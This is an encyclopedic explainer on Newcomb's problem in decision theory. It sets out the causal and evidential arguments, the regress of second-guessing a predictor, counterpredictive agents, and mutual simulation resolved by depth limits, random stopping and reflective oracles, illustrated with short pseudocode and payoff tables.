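# Newcomb's problem and the regress of second-guessing: decision procedures that settle on one-boxing

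## What is Newcomb's problem, and what are the standard answers?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. The agent may take one box or two. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice and uses the forecast to decide whether to put a million dollars in one of the boxes. Two principles that hardly anyone questions in everyday decisions lead to opposite choices here, so philosophers use the problem to test rival theories of rational choice.

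The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from David Kruskal of Princeton at a cocktail party, and made it famous with his 1969 article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In that article, Nozick observed that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which answer it is. After Scientific American ran a column on the problem in July 1973, Nozick tallied the first 148 letters from readers who tried to solve it. He reported in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) that 89 were for one box, 37 were for two, and the rest were for cheating or rejecting the question. Professional philosophers lean the other way, with 39.0% choosing two boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia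 article *Newcomb's problem*.

### The set-up

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps the contents. The opaque box holds the million if the predictor forecast one-boxing and is empty if the predictor forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

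| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists many further conditions that rule out easy ways around the problem. The predictor belongs to the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them, and the agent has plenty of time to think afterwards. The agent cares only about the money it gets from this one game, and values each extra dollar as much as the last. Nozick had already ruled out deciding by coin toss by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random.

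One condition on Neal's list is that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including which way it is leaning, should change its estimate of how likely the forecast is to match whichever act it finally picks. This is stricter than it seems, since it rules out an agent that could work out the forecast for itself. Such an agent would know, for each act, whether the predictor had got it right.

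### The argument for taking both boxes

If the opaque box contains the million, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both cases, so the agent does not need to know which case it is in. Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better in every possible state of the world. Under the dominance principle, an agent should prefer the dominant act.

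Dominance reasoning is safe only where the choice has no influence on which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. Her reasoning fails because studying changes her chance of passing. Two-boxers point out that Newcomb's problem meets the requirement, since the predictor set up the boxes before the agent began to choose.

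The textbook chapter in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would pay more. She signals "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed and well-meaning adviser would say, and can follow the advice without looking at the signal or having the friend.

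Causal decision theory (CDT) generalises this reasoning. A CDT agent chooses the act that it expects to cause the best result, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. In the version due to the philosopher David Lewis, the agent lists the possible states *K* of everything outside its influence, gives each a probability that does not vary with the act, and averages:

EU(act) = sum over *K* of P(*K*) × U(*K* and act)

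Here U is the value of an outcome, which in this problem is the amount of money the agent gets. The only relevant factor outside the agent's influence is whether the opaque box is full, which has probability *q*. One-boxing is then worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is.

Because *q* drops out, a CDT agent can be quite sure that the predictor foresaw two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, and still take both boxes. Many of the letter-writers missed this. They read the dominance argument as a scheme for outwitting the predictor, and objected that the predictor would have foreseen it. Nozick replied in Gardner's column that the two-boxer fully expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks two-boxing is best.

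### The argument for taking one box

The opposing argument starts from the predictor's record. If the agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor very probably forecast that and put the million in it. If the agent takes both boxes, the predictor very probably forecast that and left the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent that wants money should therefore take only the opaque box.

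Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the general form of this argument. An EDT agent chooses the act with the highest expected value, given that it performs the act. It treats its own choice as a piece of evidence about the world, and weights each state *S* by the probability of that state conditional on the act:

EU(act) = sum over *S* of P(*S* given act) × U(*S* and act)

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, paraphrases the rule of evidential decision theory (EDT) as taking the actions one would be glad to hear one had taken. Formally, EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) are very similar. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) locates the difference in how the action affects the agent's belief about the hidden state. Deciding to take one box raises the EDT agent's probability that the opaque box is full but leaves the CDT agent's unchanged.

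How good must the predictor be before an EDT agent takes one box? Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is correct, the same for either choice. Then:

- One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − *p* × $1,000,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2*p* × $1,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when the predictor's accuracy *p* is above 0.5005. At exactly 0.5005, each choice has an expected value of $500,500. At 51% accuracy, the expected value is $510,000 for one-boxing and $491,000 for two-boxing.

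So the theories conflict even when the predictor is not nearly infallible. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general cut-off for the predictor's accuracy, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If money matters less the more of it one has, *r* is somewhat above 0.001 and the cut-off is slightly higher. Lewis concluded that even quite a poor predictor would be accurate enough, such as another person who faces the same choice and thinks somewhat as the agent does. Neal argues that a predictor could reach the required accuracy today by using ordinary statistical patterns in who chooses what. Neal himself favours two-boxing in such cases.

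The predictor's accuracy has to hold for each choice, or at least on average across the two, and a high overall success rate doesn't guarantee this. If 99 people in 100 take one box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time, yet every two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. Its accuracy is 100% for one-boxers and 0% for two-boxers, which averages to 50%, and an EDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

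### What each kind of agent earns

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%. EDT agents take one box and average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. CDT agents take both and average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxers regard this as close to a proof that they are right, because the only goal was money and their method earns ninety times as much.

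Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the situation to air travel, where people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but not because they bought the more expensive ticket. Most one-boxers face a full opaque box and in effect choose $1,000,000 over $1,001,000, while most two-boxers face an empty one and choose $1,000 over nothing. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards agents for the choice it predicts, regardless of how they reach it, so any agent can get the $1,000,000 by predictably taking one box.

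Some of this dispute depends on what the predictor bases the forecast on. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a population. He finds that the answer depends on how much a switch from EDT to CDT would raise the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the rise is smaller than the ratio of the two prizes, here 0.001, CDT agents earn more. For example, if the predictor uses only age and schooling, switching to CDT would not change the forecast, and those who switched would earn $1,000 more. If the forecast is 99% accurate for followers of either theory, the rise is 0.98, and EDT agents earn $979,000 more, which is the gap between the two averages above. Earnings therefore favour one-boxing only when the forecast tracks how the agent decides. Most of the literature on second-guessing assumes such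 a predictor.

EDT has its own problem, which Nozick raised early. In his example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease in one's thirties and also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and few have disagreed, since the man's career has no effect on who his father was. Yet the man, like the one-boxer, has picked the act that would be better news. Anyone who one-boxes but would still choose the academic career needs to explain how the two cases differ.

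### Acts and policies

Yudkowsky distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the gene case by moving the decision earlier. Even a CDT agent would bind itself to take only the opaque box if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because the binding would cause the predictor to put the million in. Resolving to avoid academia, however, would not change whether the agent has the gene. Defenders of CDT can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box when the time comes.

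That position depends on separating acts from policies. An act is what the agent does now, with the boxes in front of it, and the agent judges it by what can still follow. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the agent judges it by the results of having that rule, including how predictors respond to it. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call choosing by the second method policy selection. The updateless and functional theories discussed in later sections grew out of the same idea.

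Without a means of binding itself, the agent has only its own reasoning, which the predictor has also had access to. Some people who wrote to Scientific American planned to sincerely decide on one box if the predictor was still observing them, and then, they hoped, change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. A predictor good enough to foresee the decision could also foresee the change of mind, and any further change prompted by realizing this. What should an agent do if it knows its reasoning has already been predicted?

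## How does modelling the predictor lead to endless second-guessing?

An agent that knows the predictor has already modelled its reasoning can try to use that knowledge. It works out what the predictor must have forecast and picks the best reply. Then it realises that the predictor would have foreseen the reply as well, and it starts again. In Newcomb's problem, this second-guessing usually runs as follows:

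1. I will take only the opaque box.
2. The predictor foresaw that, so the box is full.
3. The box will stay full whatever I do now, so I should take both and get $1,001,000.
4. The predictor foresaw that too, so the box is empty and I will get $1,000.
5. If I had settled on one box, the predictor would have foreseen that instead, and I would get $1,000,000. So I should take only the opaque box.

Line 5 leads back to line 1, so the argument has no stopping point. Resolving to stop after, say, seven reversals doesn't help, because a predictor that knows the agent well can predict which choice it will stop on. The agent gets the million if it stops on one box and the thousand if it stops on two, just as it would without the reversals.

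### Two rules for the forecast

Line 3 compares the payoffs of each act with the forecast held fixed, while line 5 lets the forecast vary with the choice. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) applies line 5's rule to a player who takes one box and gets the million. Under that rule, if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have anticipated it and she would have got $1,000, rather than the $1,001,000 she would have got under line 3's rule.

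An agent can easily slip from one rule to the other because each seems right at a different time. Nintil's *Oneboxing and twoboxing in Newcomb's dilemma* describes an agent that hears about the problem before the money goes in and rejects a last-minute switch because the predictor would foresee it. At that stage the forecast depends on what the agent intends. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the forecast is settled and the agent is again tempted to take both. An agent that alternates between imagining itself before and after the boxes are filled will keep changing rules.

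Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, treat the varying rule as correct throughout. They argue that a player's psychology shapes both the forecast and the choice, so a rational player who chose differently would also have seemed different to the predictor. They give the analogy of a golfer who reasons that her follow-through cannot affect a ball already in flight, and so plans to stop her swing at impact. She will hit bad shots, because the two halves of a swing are not independent. If the predictor had merely been lucky so far, they would take both boxes. But a common cause is not enough to justify the varying rule, because the gene in Nozick's example is also a common cause, and hardly anyone thinks the man should let it vary with his choice of career.

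Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, put the two rules into mathematical form. Let *y* be the agent's choice and *g* the predictor's forecast. There are two ways to break up their joint probability:

- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* given *y*) × P(*y*). The predictor's skill fixes the first factor and the agent sets the second. The agent does best by taking one box.
- P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* given *g*) × P(*g*). The predictor sets the second factor. The agent sets the first, and must set it to the same value for every *g*, since it cannot see the forecast. The agent does best by taking both.

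Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both of these games at once. Suppose the forecast is right with probability α for either choice, where α is above ½. A forecast of one-boxing then has probability α if the agent takes one box and 1 − α if the agent takes both. If the choice is independent of the forecast, these probabilities must be equal, which is impossible when α is above ½. The only exception is an agent who is certain to make one particular choice. For example, if an agent takes both boxes with probability ¾ regardless of the forecast, no predictor can be right about it more than 75% of the time.

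Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from failing to specify which game is being played. Neal objects that their second game removes the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A forecast can be correlated with the choice without being causally dependent on it, and the causal argument for two boxes needs only the lack of causal dependence. Neal's objection seems right, so Wolpert and Benford's proof probably doesn't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. It does support the narrower conclusion that an argument cannot let the forecast vary with the choice at one step and treat it as independent at the next.

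An agent that sticks to one rule does not swing:

| Choice the agent currently expects to make | Best choice if the forecast is fixed | Best choice if the forecast varies |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

Each rule gives the same answer in both rows. An agent that always picks the best response to a fixed forecast chooses two-boxing immediately and never switches. So CDT doesn't cause endless second-guessing in the standard problem, although people often say it does. If CDT goes wrong there, it does so by settling on the choice that leaves the agent poorer.

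"Infinite regress" is a loose name for several different failures, and fixing one may not fix another. Short programs make the differences easier to see.

### A computation that never ends

Suppose the agent refuses to choose until it knows the forecast, and tries to find out by running the predictor's program. The predictor's program makes its forecast by running the agent's.

```
agent():
    forecast = predictor()
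    return the act that pays most, given forecast

predictor():
    return agent()
```

The trace is:

```
agent() calls predictor()
    predictor() calls agent()
        agent() calls predictor()
            predictor() calls agent()
                ...
```

None of these calls ever returns a value, so the agent never has even a tentative choice to revise. The payoffs don't cause this. Taking both boxes pays most against either forecast, so the agent could have chosen without making the call, but as written it runs forever. A time limit on either program would end the calls, though that program would have to guess when its time ran out.

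### A choice that never stops changing

The next agent assumes, without running the predictor, that the predictor foresaw its current choice. It alternates between the two rules, as in the monologue above.

```
choice = "one box"
repeat forever:
    if choice == "one box":
        choice = "both boxes"   # the box is full: hold that fixed
    else:
        choice = "one box"      # the forecast would have varied
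```

| Pass | Choice at the start | Supposed contents of the opaque box | Revised choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | $1,000,000 | Both boxes |
| 2 | Both boxes | Nothing | One box |
| 3 | One box | $1,000,000 | Both boxes |

Each pass of reasoning gives a definite answer, which the next pass overturns. The procedure has no *fixed point*, meaning a choice the agent would still make after taking into account that the predictor foresaw it.

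In some other problems, an agent can end up in this state while following CDT consistently. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom 2001) adds a second forecaster, the Metapredictor. The ordinary predictor may already have filled the opaque box based on a forecast, or it may wait and fill the box after seeing what the agent takes. The Metapredictor, which has an excellent record, tells the agent that either the agent will take both boxes and the predictor will act afterwards, or the agent will take one box and the predictor has already acted.

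A CDT agent that expects to take both boxes concludes that the predictor has not yet acted. The agent's choice will then cause the box to be full or empty, so it should take one box. But if it expects to take one box, it concludes that the contents are already settled, so it should take both. Bostrom notes that this reasoning never ends. Death in Damascus, where a man expects Death to be waiting in whichever city he decides to go to, has the same structure. Neal finds that CDT can also be unstable in "Newcomb insurance", a variant with two successive decisions, if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, though he thinks there are reasonable ways to resolve the instability.

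### A stable choice that pays badly

A CDT agent in the standard problem, where the predictor is 99% accurate, can revise its beliefs about the forecast any number of times and still reach a decision quickly.

```
choice = "one box"
repeat:
    if choice == "one box": q = 0.99   # chance the box is full
    else:                   q = 0.01
    value_one  = q * 1,000,000
    value_both = q * 1,000,000 + 1,000
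    new_choice = whichever act has the higher value
    if new_choice == choice: return choice
    choice = new_choice
```

| Pass | Choice at the start | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One box | $990,000 | $991,000 | Both boxes |
| 2 | Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 | Both boxes, so the program stops |

Of the two choices, only two-boxing is a fixed point of this procedure. Decision theorists call a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it, and for a CDT agent only two-boxing is ratifiable here. Viger and colleagues describe a philosophy student on a game show who takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000. She mutters that it was a good thing she took both or she would have got nothing, which is right given her rule.

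This agent would have to evaluate its options differently to choose one box, and a two-boxer will deny that there is any reason to do so. More time to think would not help, because the agent has already finished deliberating. A trick for ending mutual simulation or a method for finding fixed points would not help either.

### Agents that defy the forecast

A more ambitious second-guesser tries to prove the predictor wrong, regardless of the payoff. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) describes a simple machine that does this. It takes as input a forecast of whether it will flash its red light or its green light, then flashes the other one. The machine is easy to build and can be fully deterministic, but no forecast it receives can be correct, even if the forecaster knows exactly how it works.

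The forecaster runs into difficulty because its own forecast is one of the causes of the event. To predict what the machine will do, the forecaster must first work out what it will itself forecast. It then sees that this forecast will be wrong and changes it, but the new one will be wrong too. Ismael points out that extra knowledge or computing power makes no difference, because the machine always acts after receiving the forecast. But a bystander who sees someone else type in "red" can easily predict green.

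Suppose, then, that Newcomb's predictor had to show the agent its forecast before the agent chose. There are four ways an agent could respond:

| Agent's pattern of response | Shown "one box" | Shown "both boxes" | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | "Both boxes" |
| Comply | One box | Both boxes | Either |
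| Defy | Both boxes | One box | Neither |

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, and discusses the cases in the last two rows. If the agent defies whatever it hears, nobody can set up the scenario as described, because the predictor must either be inaccurate or keep the forecast to itself. If the agent complies, the predictor can control it by choosing which forecast to reveal. In Newcomb's problem the predictor could then decide whether the agent leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the agent can choose its pattern of response to its own advantage. An agent that wants money has no reason to choose defiance, which gains it $1,000 if the forecast is "one box" but loses it $1,000 if the forecast is "both boxes".

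A forecast can still be correct if the agent never sees it. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst explains that a perfect predictor and a defiant machine can exist together unless the predictor makes a forecast about the machine, the machine receives it, and the machine works properly. Dorst also observes that a predictor outside the universe could forecast everything in it, including defiant machines, because its forecasts would not be physical events that a machine could react to. Newcomb's predictor is inside the universe, but it avoids the conflict for the same reason as long as its forecast stays sealed in the opaque box until the agent has chosen.

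Secrecy may not be enough, however, if the agent can work out the forecast for itself. Scriven (1965) examined this case in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*. He called an agent "contrapredictive" if it values surprising the predictor more than the difference between its best and worst options. He supposed that such an agent has all the predictor's information and can calculate what follows from it before choosing. Suppose the information correctly implies that the agent will do *A*. The agent can draw the same conclusion, so it does something else, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false forecast or none at all. Scriven considered this worse than having to keep forecasts secret, since in his case there is no true forecast to keep secret.

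Scriven allowed for exceptions, such as a predictor with information that the agent doesn't know it has. A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson answered many people's first objection, that the predictor could work out its forecast and then reverse it. This fails because the agent reproduces the whole process, however many reversals it includes, and defies the final result.

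Lewis and Richardson found a different flaw in Scriven's proof, which needs both sides to finish their calculations. A predictor that runs out of time has merely failed through lack of resources, and an agent that runs out of time never learns which prediction to defy. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. For any given agent, some predictor could do enough to finish, and for any given predictor, some agent could, but it doesn't follow that there is a pair in which both finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that there is. If only the predictor finishes, its forecast is correct, and if the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess.

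If both sides can calculate for as long as they need, neither ever finishes. If one did, the other could eventually finish too, and Lewis and Richardson argued that they cannot both finish. This is the same failure as the two programs that call each other forever, and Lewis and Richardson denied that such endless calculation is possible even in principle.

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem avoids this by hiding the forecast and giving the agent no way to calculate it. An agent that wants to defy the forecast can then only guess what it is. If it guesses that the predictor forecast one-boxing and takes both boxes to defy it, a good enough predictor will have foreseen both the guess and the defiance, and left the opaque box empty.

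## What happens when the agent and the predictor simulate each other?

Instead of guessing the forecast, an agent can try to run the predictor's program. But if the predictor works by running the agent's program, the two programs call each other forever. Several methods end the loop, and each gives a definite choice. That choice depends on what the programs do when the simulation stops and on how the agent responds to a forecast.

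A copier is an agent that does whatever the predictor forecast, and an inverter is one that does the opposite. A best replier treats the forecast as fixed and chooses the act that pays most, which in Newcomb's problem is always taking both boxes.

### A limit on depth

The simplest remedy is a counter that goes down by one with each simulation. When it reaches zero, the agent's program returns a default answer without simulating anything.

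```
agent(n):
    if n == 0: return default
    forecast = predictor(n)
    return respond(forecast)

predictor(n):
    return agent(n - 1)
```

If the default is one-boxing, the three agents choose as follows. The forecast in each row is the choice in the row above.

| Depth limit *n* | Copier | Inverter | Best replier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One box | One box | One box |
| 1 | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
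| 2 | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| 3 | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The copier passes the default up unchanged through any number of levels. It gets $1,000,000 if the programmer set the default to "one box" and $1,000 if the programmer set it to "both boxes". The amounts of money in the boxes don't affect its choice.

The inverter's choice depends on whether the limit is odd or even, so raising the limit never settles the choice. The predictor is always wrong about what the inverter will do, because it simulates an agent with one level fewer than the real one. With a one-boxing default, the inverter gets $1,001,000, the largest possible prize, at every odd limit and nothing at every even limit from 2 upwards.

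The best replier takes both boxes at every limit above zero. At a limit of 1 it gets $1,001,000, because the forecast is just the one-boxing default. At limits of 2 or more, the predictor simulates an agent that is replying to a forecast, so the best replier gets $1,000.

### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced the fixed limit with a small chance of stopping at each level. He studied games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's source code before acting. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each of two players either gives the other $3 (cooperates) or keeps $1 (defects). Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

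Earlier work had found a program that sustains cooperation by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but an extra space in the other player's code is enough to break this. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result would be less fragile, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. Since each level of simulation has a chance ε of stopping, the chain ends with probability 1. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

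The same device works in Newcomb's problem. Let the stopping chance be 0.01, and let stopping mean one-boxing:

```
agent():
    with probability 0.01: return "one box"
    forecast = predictor()
    return respond(forecast)

predictor():
    return agent()
```

The predictor runs this program before filling the boxes, and the agent runs it again when it chooses. Suppose that the two runs make their random draws independently, and let *p* be the probability that a run returns "one box". For the copier:

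*p* = 0.01 + 0.99*p*, so *p* = 1

Every chain of simulations eventually stops. The last run in the chain chooses one box, and each level above copies that choice, so the copier always takes one box and gets $1,000,000. On average its program runs 100 times, counting the first run.

For the inverter:

*p* = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/1.99, or about 0.5025

The inverter wins *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 on average, which is about $503,010. The forecast matches the inverter's choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or 50.001%. This is below the 50.05% at which EDT starts to favour one box, so the inverter is no longer facing Newcomb's problem as stated.

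The predictor loses accuracy because its random draws are independent of the agent's. If it could copy the agent's stream of random numbers as well as its program, its simulation would match the agent's actual run and every prediction would be right. The inverter would still average $503,010, because its chances of finding the million and of taking the thousand would be the same as before. If the predictor instead followed Nozick's rule of leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random, the inverter would average only about $497.

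Changing the default from one box to both boxes makes the copier's equation *p* = 0.99*p*, so *p* = 0 and the copier always two-boxes. The full set of results is:

| Agent | Act on stopping | Chance of one-boxing | Average winnings | Forecasts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | One box | 100% | $1,000,000 | 100% |
| Copier | Both boxes | 0% | $1,000 | 100% |
| Inverter | One box | 50.3% | $503,010 | 50.0% |
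| Inverter | Both boxes | 49.7% | $497,990 | 50.0% |
| Best replier | One box | 1% | $10,990 | 98.0% |
| Best replier | Both boxes | 0% | $1,000 | 100% |

If the copier had no chance of stopping, its equation would be *p* = *p*, which every probability satisfies. Even a tiny chance of stopping leaves only one solution, but the programmer picks that solution by choosing the default. Random stopping therefore lets an agent that already copies forecasts reach one-boxing, but it gives the best replier no reason to one-box, so the best replier does so only when the random draw forces it to.

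A player in a program game can compare programs by their results before any of them runs, and so may have reason to submit a copier. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, states that two of the random-stopping programs cooperate, and that neither player gains by switching, as long as neither stopping chance is above 2/3 and at least one is above zero. The limit of 2/3 follows from the payoffs above. A player whose program cooperates with probability *q* keeps $1 with probability 1 − *q*, and receives $3 with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Raising *q* does not lower the player's expected payoff as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means that ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld also proved that the random-stopping program cooperates with programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will.

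The corresponding sum for Newcomb's problem is more lopsided. Suppose that the predictor forecasts one-boxing outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the agent's program, which one-boxes with probability *q*. The average winnings are then:

$1,000,000 × (ε + (1 − ε)*q*) + $1,000 × (1 − *q*)

Raising *q* increases the expected payoff whenever 1 − ε is above 0.001. Someone choosing a program in advance should therefore choose one that one-boxes, unless the predictor runs it less than one time in a thousand. A CDT agent would make the same choice, because submitting a program binds the agent in advance.

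Random stopping can be slow because the expected number of runs is 1/ε, so a program that stops less often takes longer to answer. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called this back-and-forth a little wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed.

The method can also fail altogether if a program simulates more than one other program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider games with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow when ε is below ½. A Newcomb predictor that took the majority verdict of three simulations to improve its accuracy would have the same problem. If the agent had a 0.01 chance of stopping, each run of it would lead to 2.97 more on average, and the process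 might never end.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by setting the depth before any simulation starts. All the programs share one random sequence, which determines the number of levels, and each program passes a shortened version of the sequence to the programs it simulates. The depth is therefore finite, however many simulations each level starts. This lets the programs sustain any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation without shared randomness cannot sustain all of these payoffs.

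### Oracles that answer at random

The methods above end the chain with an arbitrary answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) does not require the chain to end. The paper starts with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the result and switched. Giving the players a device that can tell whether any ordinary program will halt does not help, because the device cannot in general predict a program that uses it.

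Fallenstein and colleagues instead imagine an oracle that programs can consult about other programs, including ones that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program *M*, which always returns 0 or 1, and a number *p*. The oracle follows three rules:

- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle answers 1.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the oracle answers 0.
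- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

An oracle that satisfies these rules for every question is called reflective, and Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist. The third rule makes this possible. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above ½, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always return 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly ½, and the rules then allow a random answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) works through this example and concludes that every reflective oracle must answer 0 or 1 with equal probability.

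The inverter can be built as a program of this kind. It queries the oracle about whether its own probability of one-boxing is above ½, then two-boxes if the answer is yes and one-boxes if it is no. The oracle has to answer at random, so instead of reversing endlessly, the inverter one-boxes half the time. If the predictor draws its forecast independently with the same odds, the inverter averages $500,500 and half the forecasts are wrong, as before.

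A copier that asks the same question and does what the answer suggests has the opposite difficulty, because too many answers are consistent. The oracle can always answer "one box", always answer "both boxes", or answer with even odds, and in each case the copier's behavior will match. The answer it gets depends on which reflective oracle it uses. Filan similarly remarked that mutual simulation could produce cooperation with reflective oracles, but that this would depend on the oracle. A stopping chance can again narrow the options. If the agent one-boxes outright with a small probability, and otherwise one-boxes with the probability that the oracle assigns to its doing so, the only consistent probability is 1.

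Fallenstein and colleagues used their oracle to build CDT agents. Let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be the expected utilities of two acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle about a program that returns 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, and chooses its act based on the answer. This probability is above ½ exactly when the first act is better. When several such agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads half the time.

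In Newcomb's problem, the same construction leads a CDT agent to take both boxes. Let the first act be taking both boxes, and divide each prize by $1,001,000 to fit the scale. For either forecast, *u*₁ − *u*₀ is about 0.001, so the program returns 1 with probability about 0.5005. This is above ½, so the oracle must answer 1, and the agent takes both boxes. Using the same reflective oracle, the agent and the predictor can model each other perfectly without looping, so the predictor forecasts this choice and the agent gets $1,000, the smaller prize.

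No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. But some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate their answers by guessing and revising. Its guesses eventually get as close as one likes, though nobody can tell when they have. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to study players who learn to predict one another, and considers limit-computability enough to make the oracles distantly plausible as a model of real reasoners. It considers the assumption that all the players use the same oracle harder to justify. The agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem would also need to share an oracle. Otherwise, the copier's oracle could answer "one box" while the predictor's answered "both boxes", and the copier would get nothing.

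Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor whose forecasts can feed into the processes it predicts. The forecasts of the usual ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, are only limit-computable, so an ordinary program cannot calculate them and act on them. Giving every program a more powerful but deterministic oracle recreates the problem, because predicting the new programs takes a still stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, programs that use the oracle can calculate the predictor's forecasts to any desired accuracy, and the predictor also covers processes that compute their behaviour from those forecasts. On any sequence of events, such a process's own probabilities can beat the predictor's by only a limited total amount, which depends on the length of the program needed to describe the process. Kusum's result makes it harder to argue that a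 good predictor of agents who reason about its forecasts is incoherent, though it gives no reason to think that anyone could build one.

### The agent may be the simulation

One argument for one-boxing starts from the possibility that the predictor simulates the agent. If the simulation is detailed enough, the agent could be unable to tell whether it is the simulated copy. In Cooper and colleagues' scheme, a simulated program likewise cannot tell that it is a simulation, because it cannot tell how many levels lie above it.

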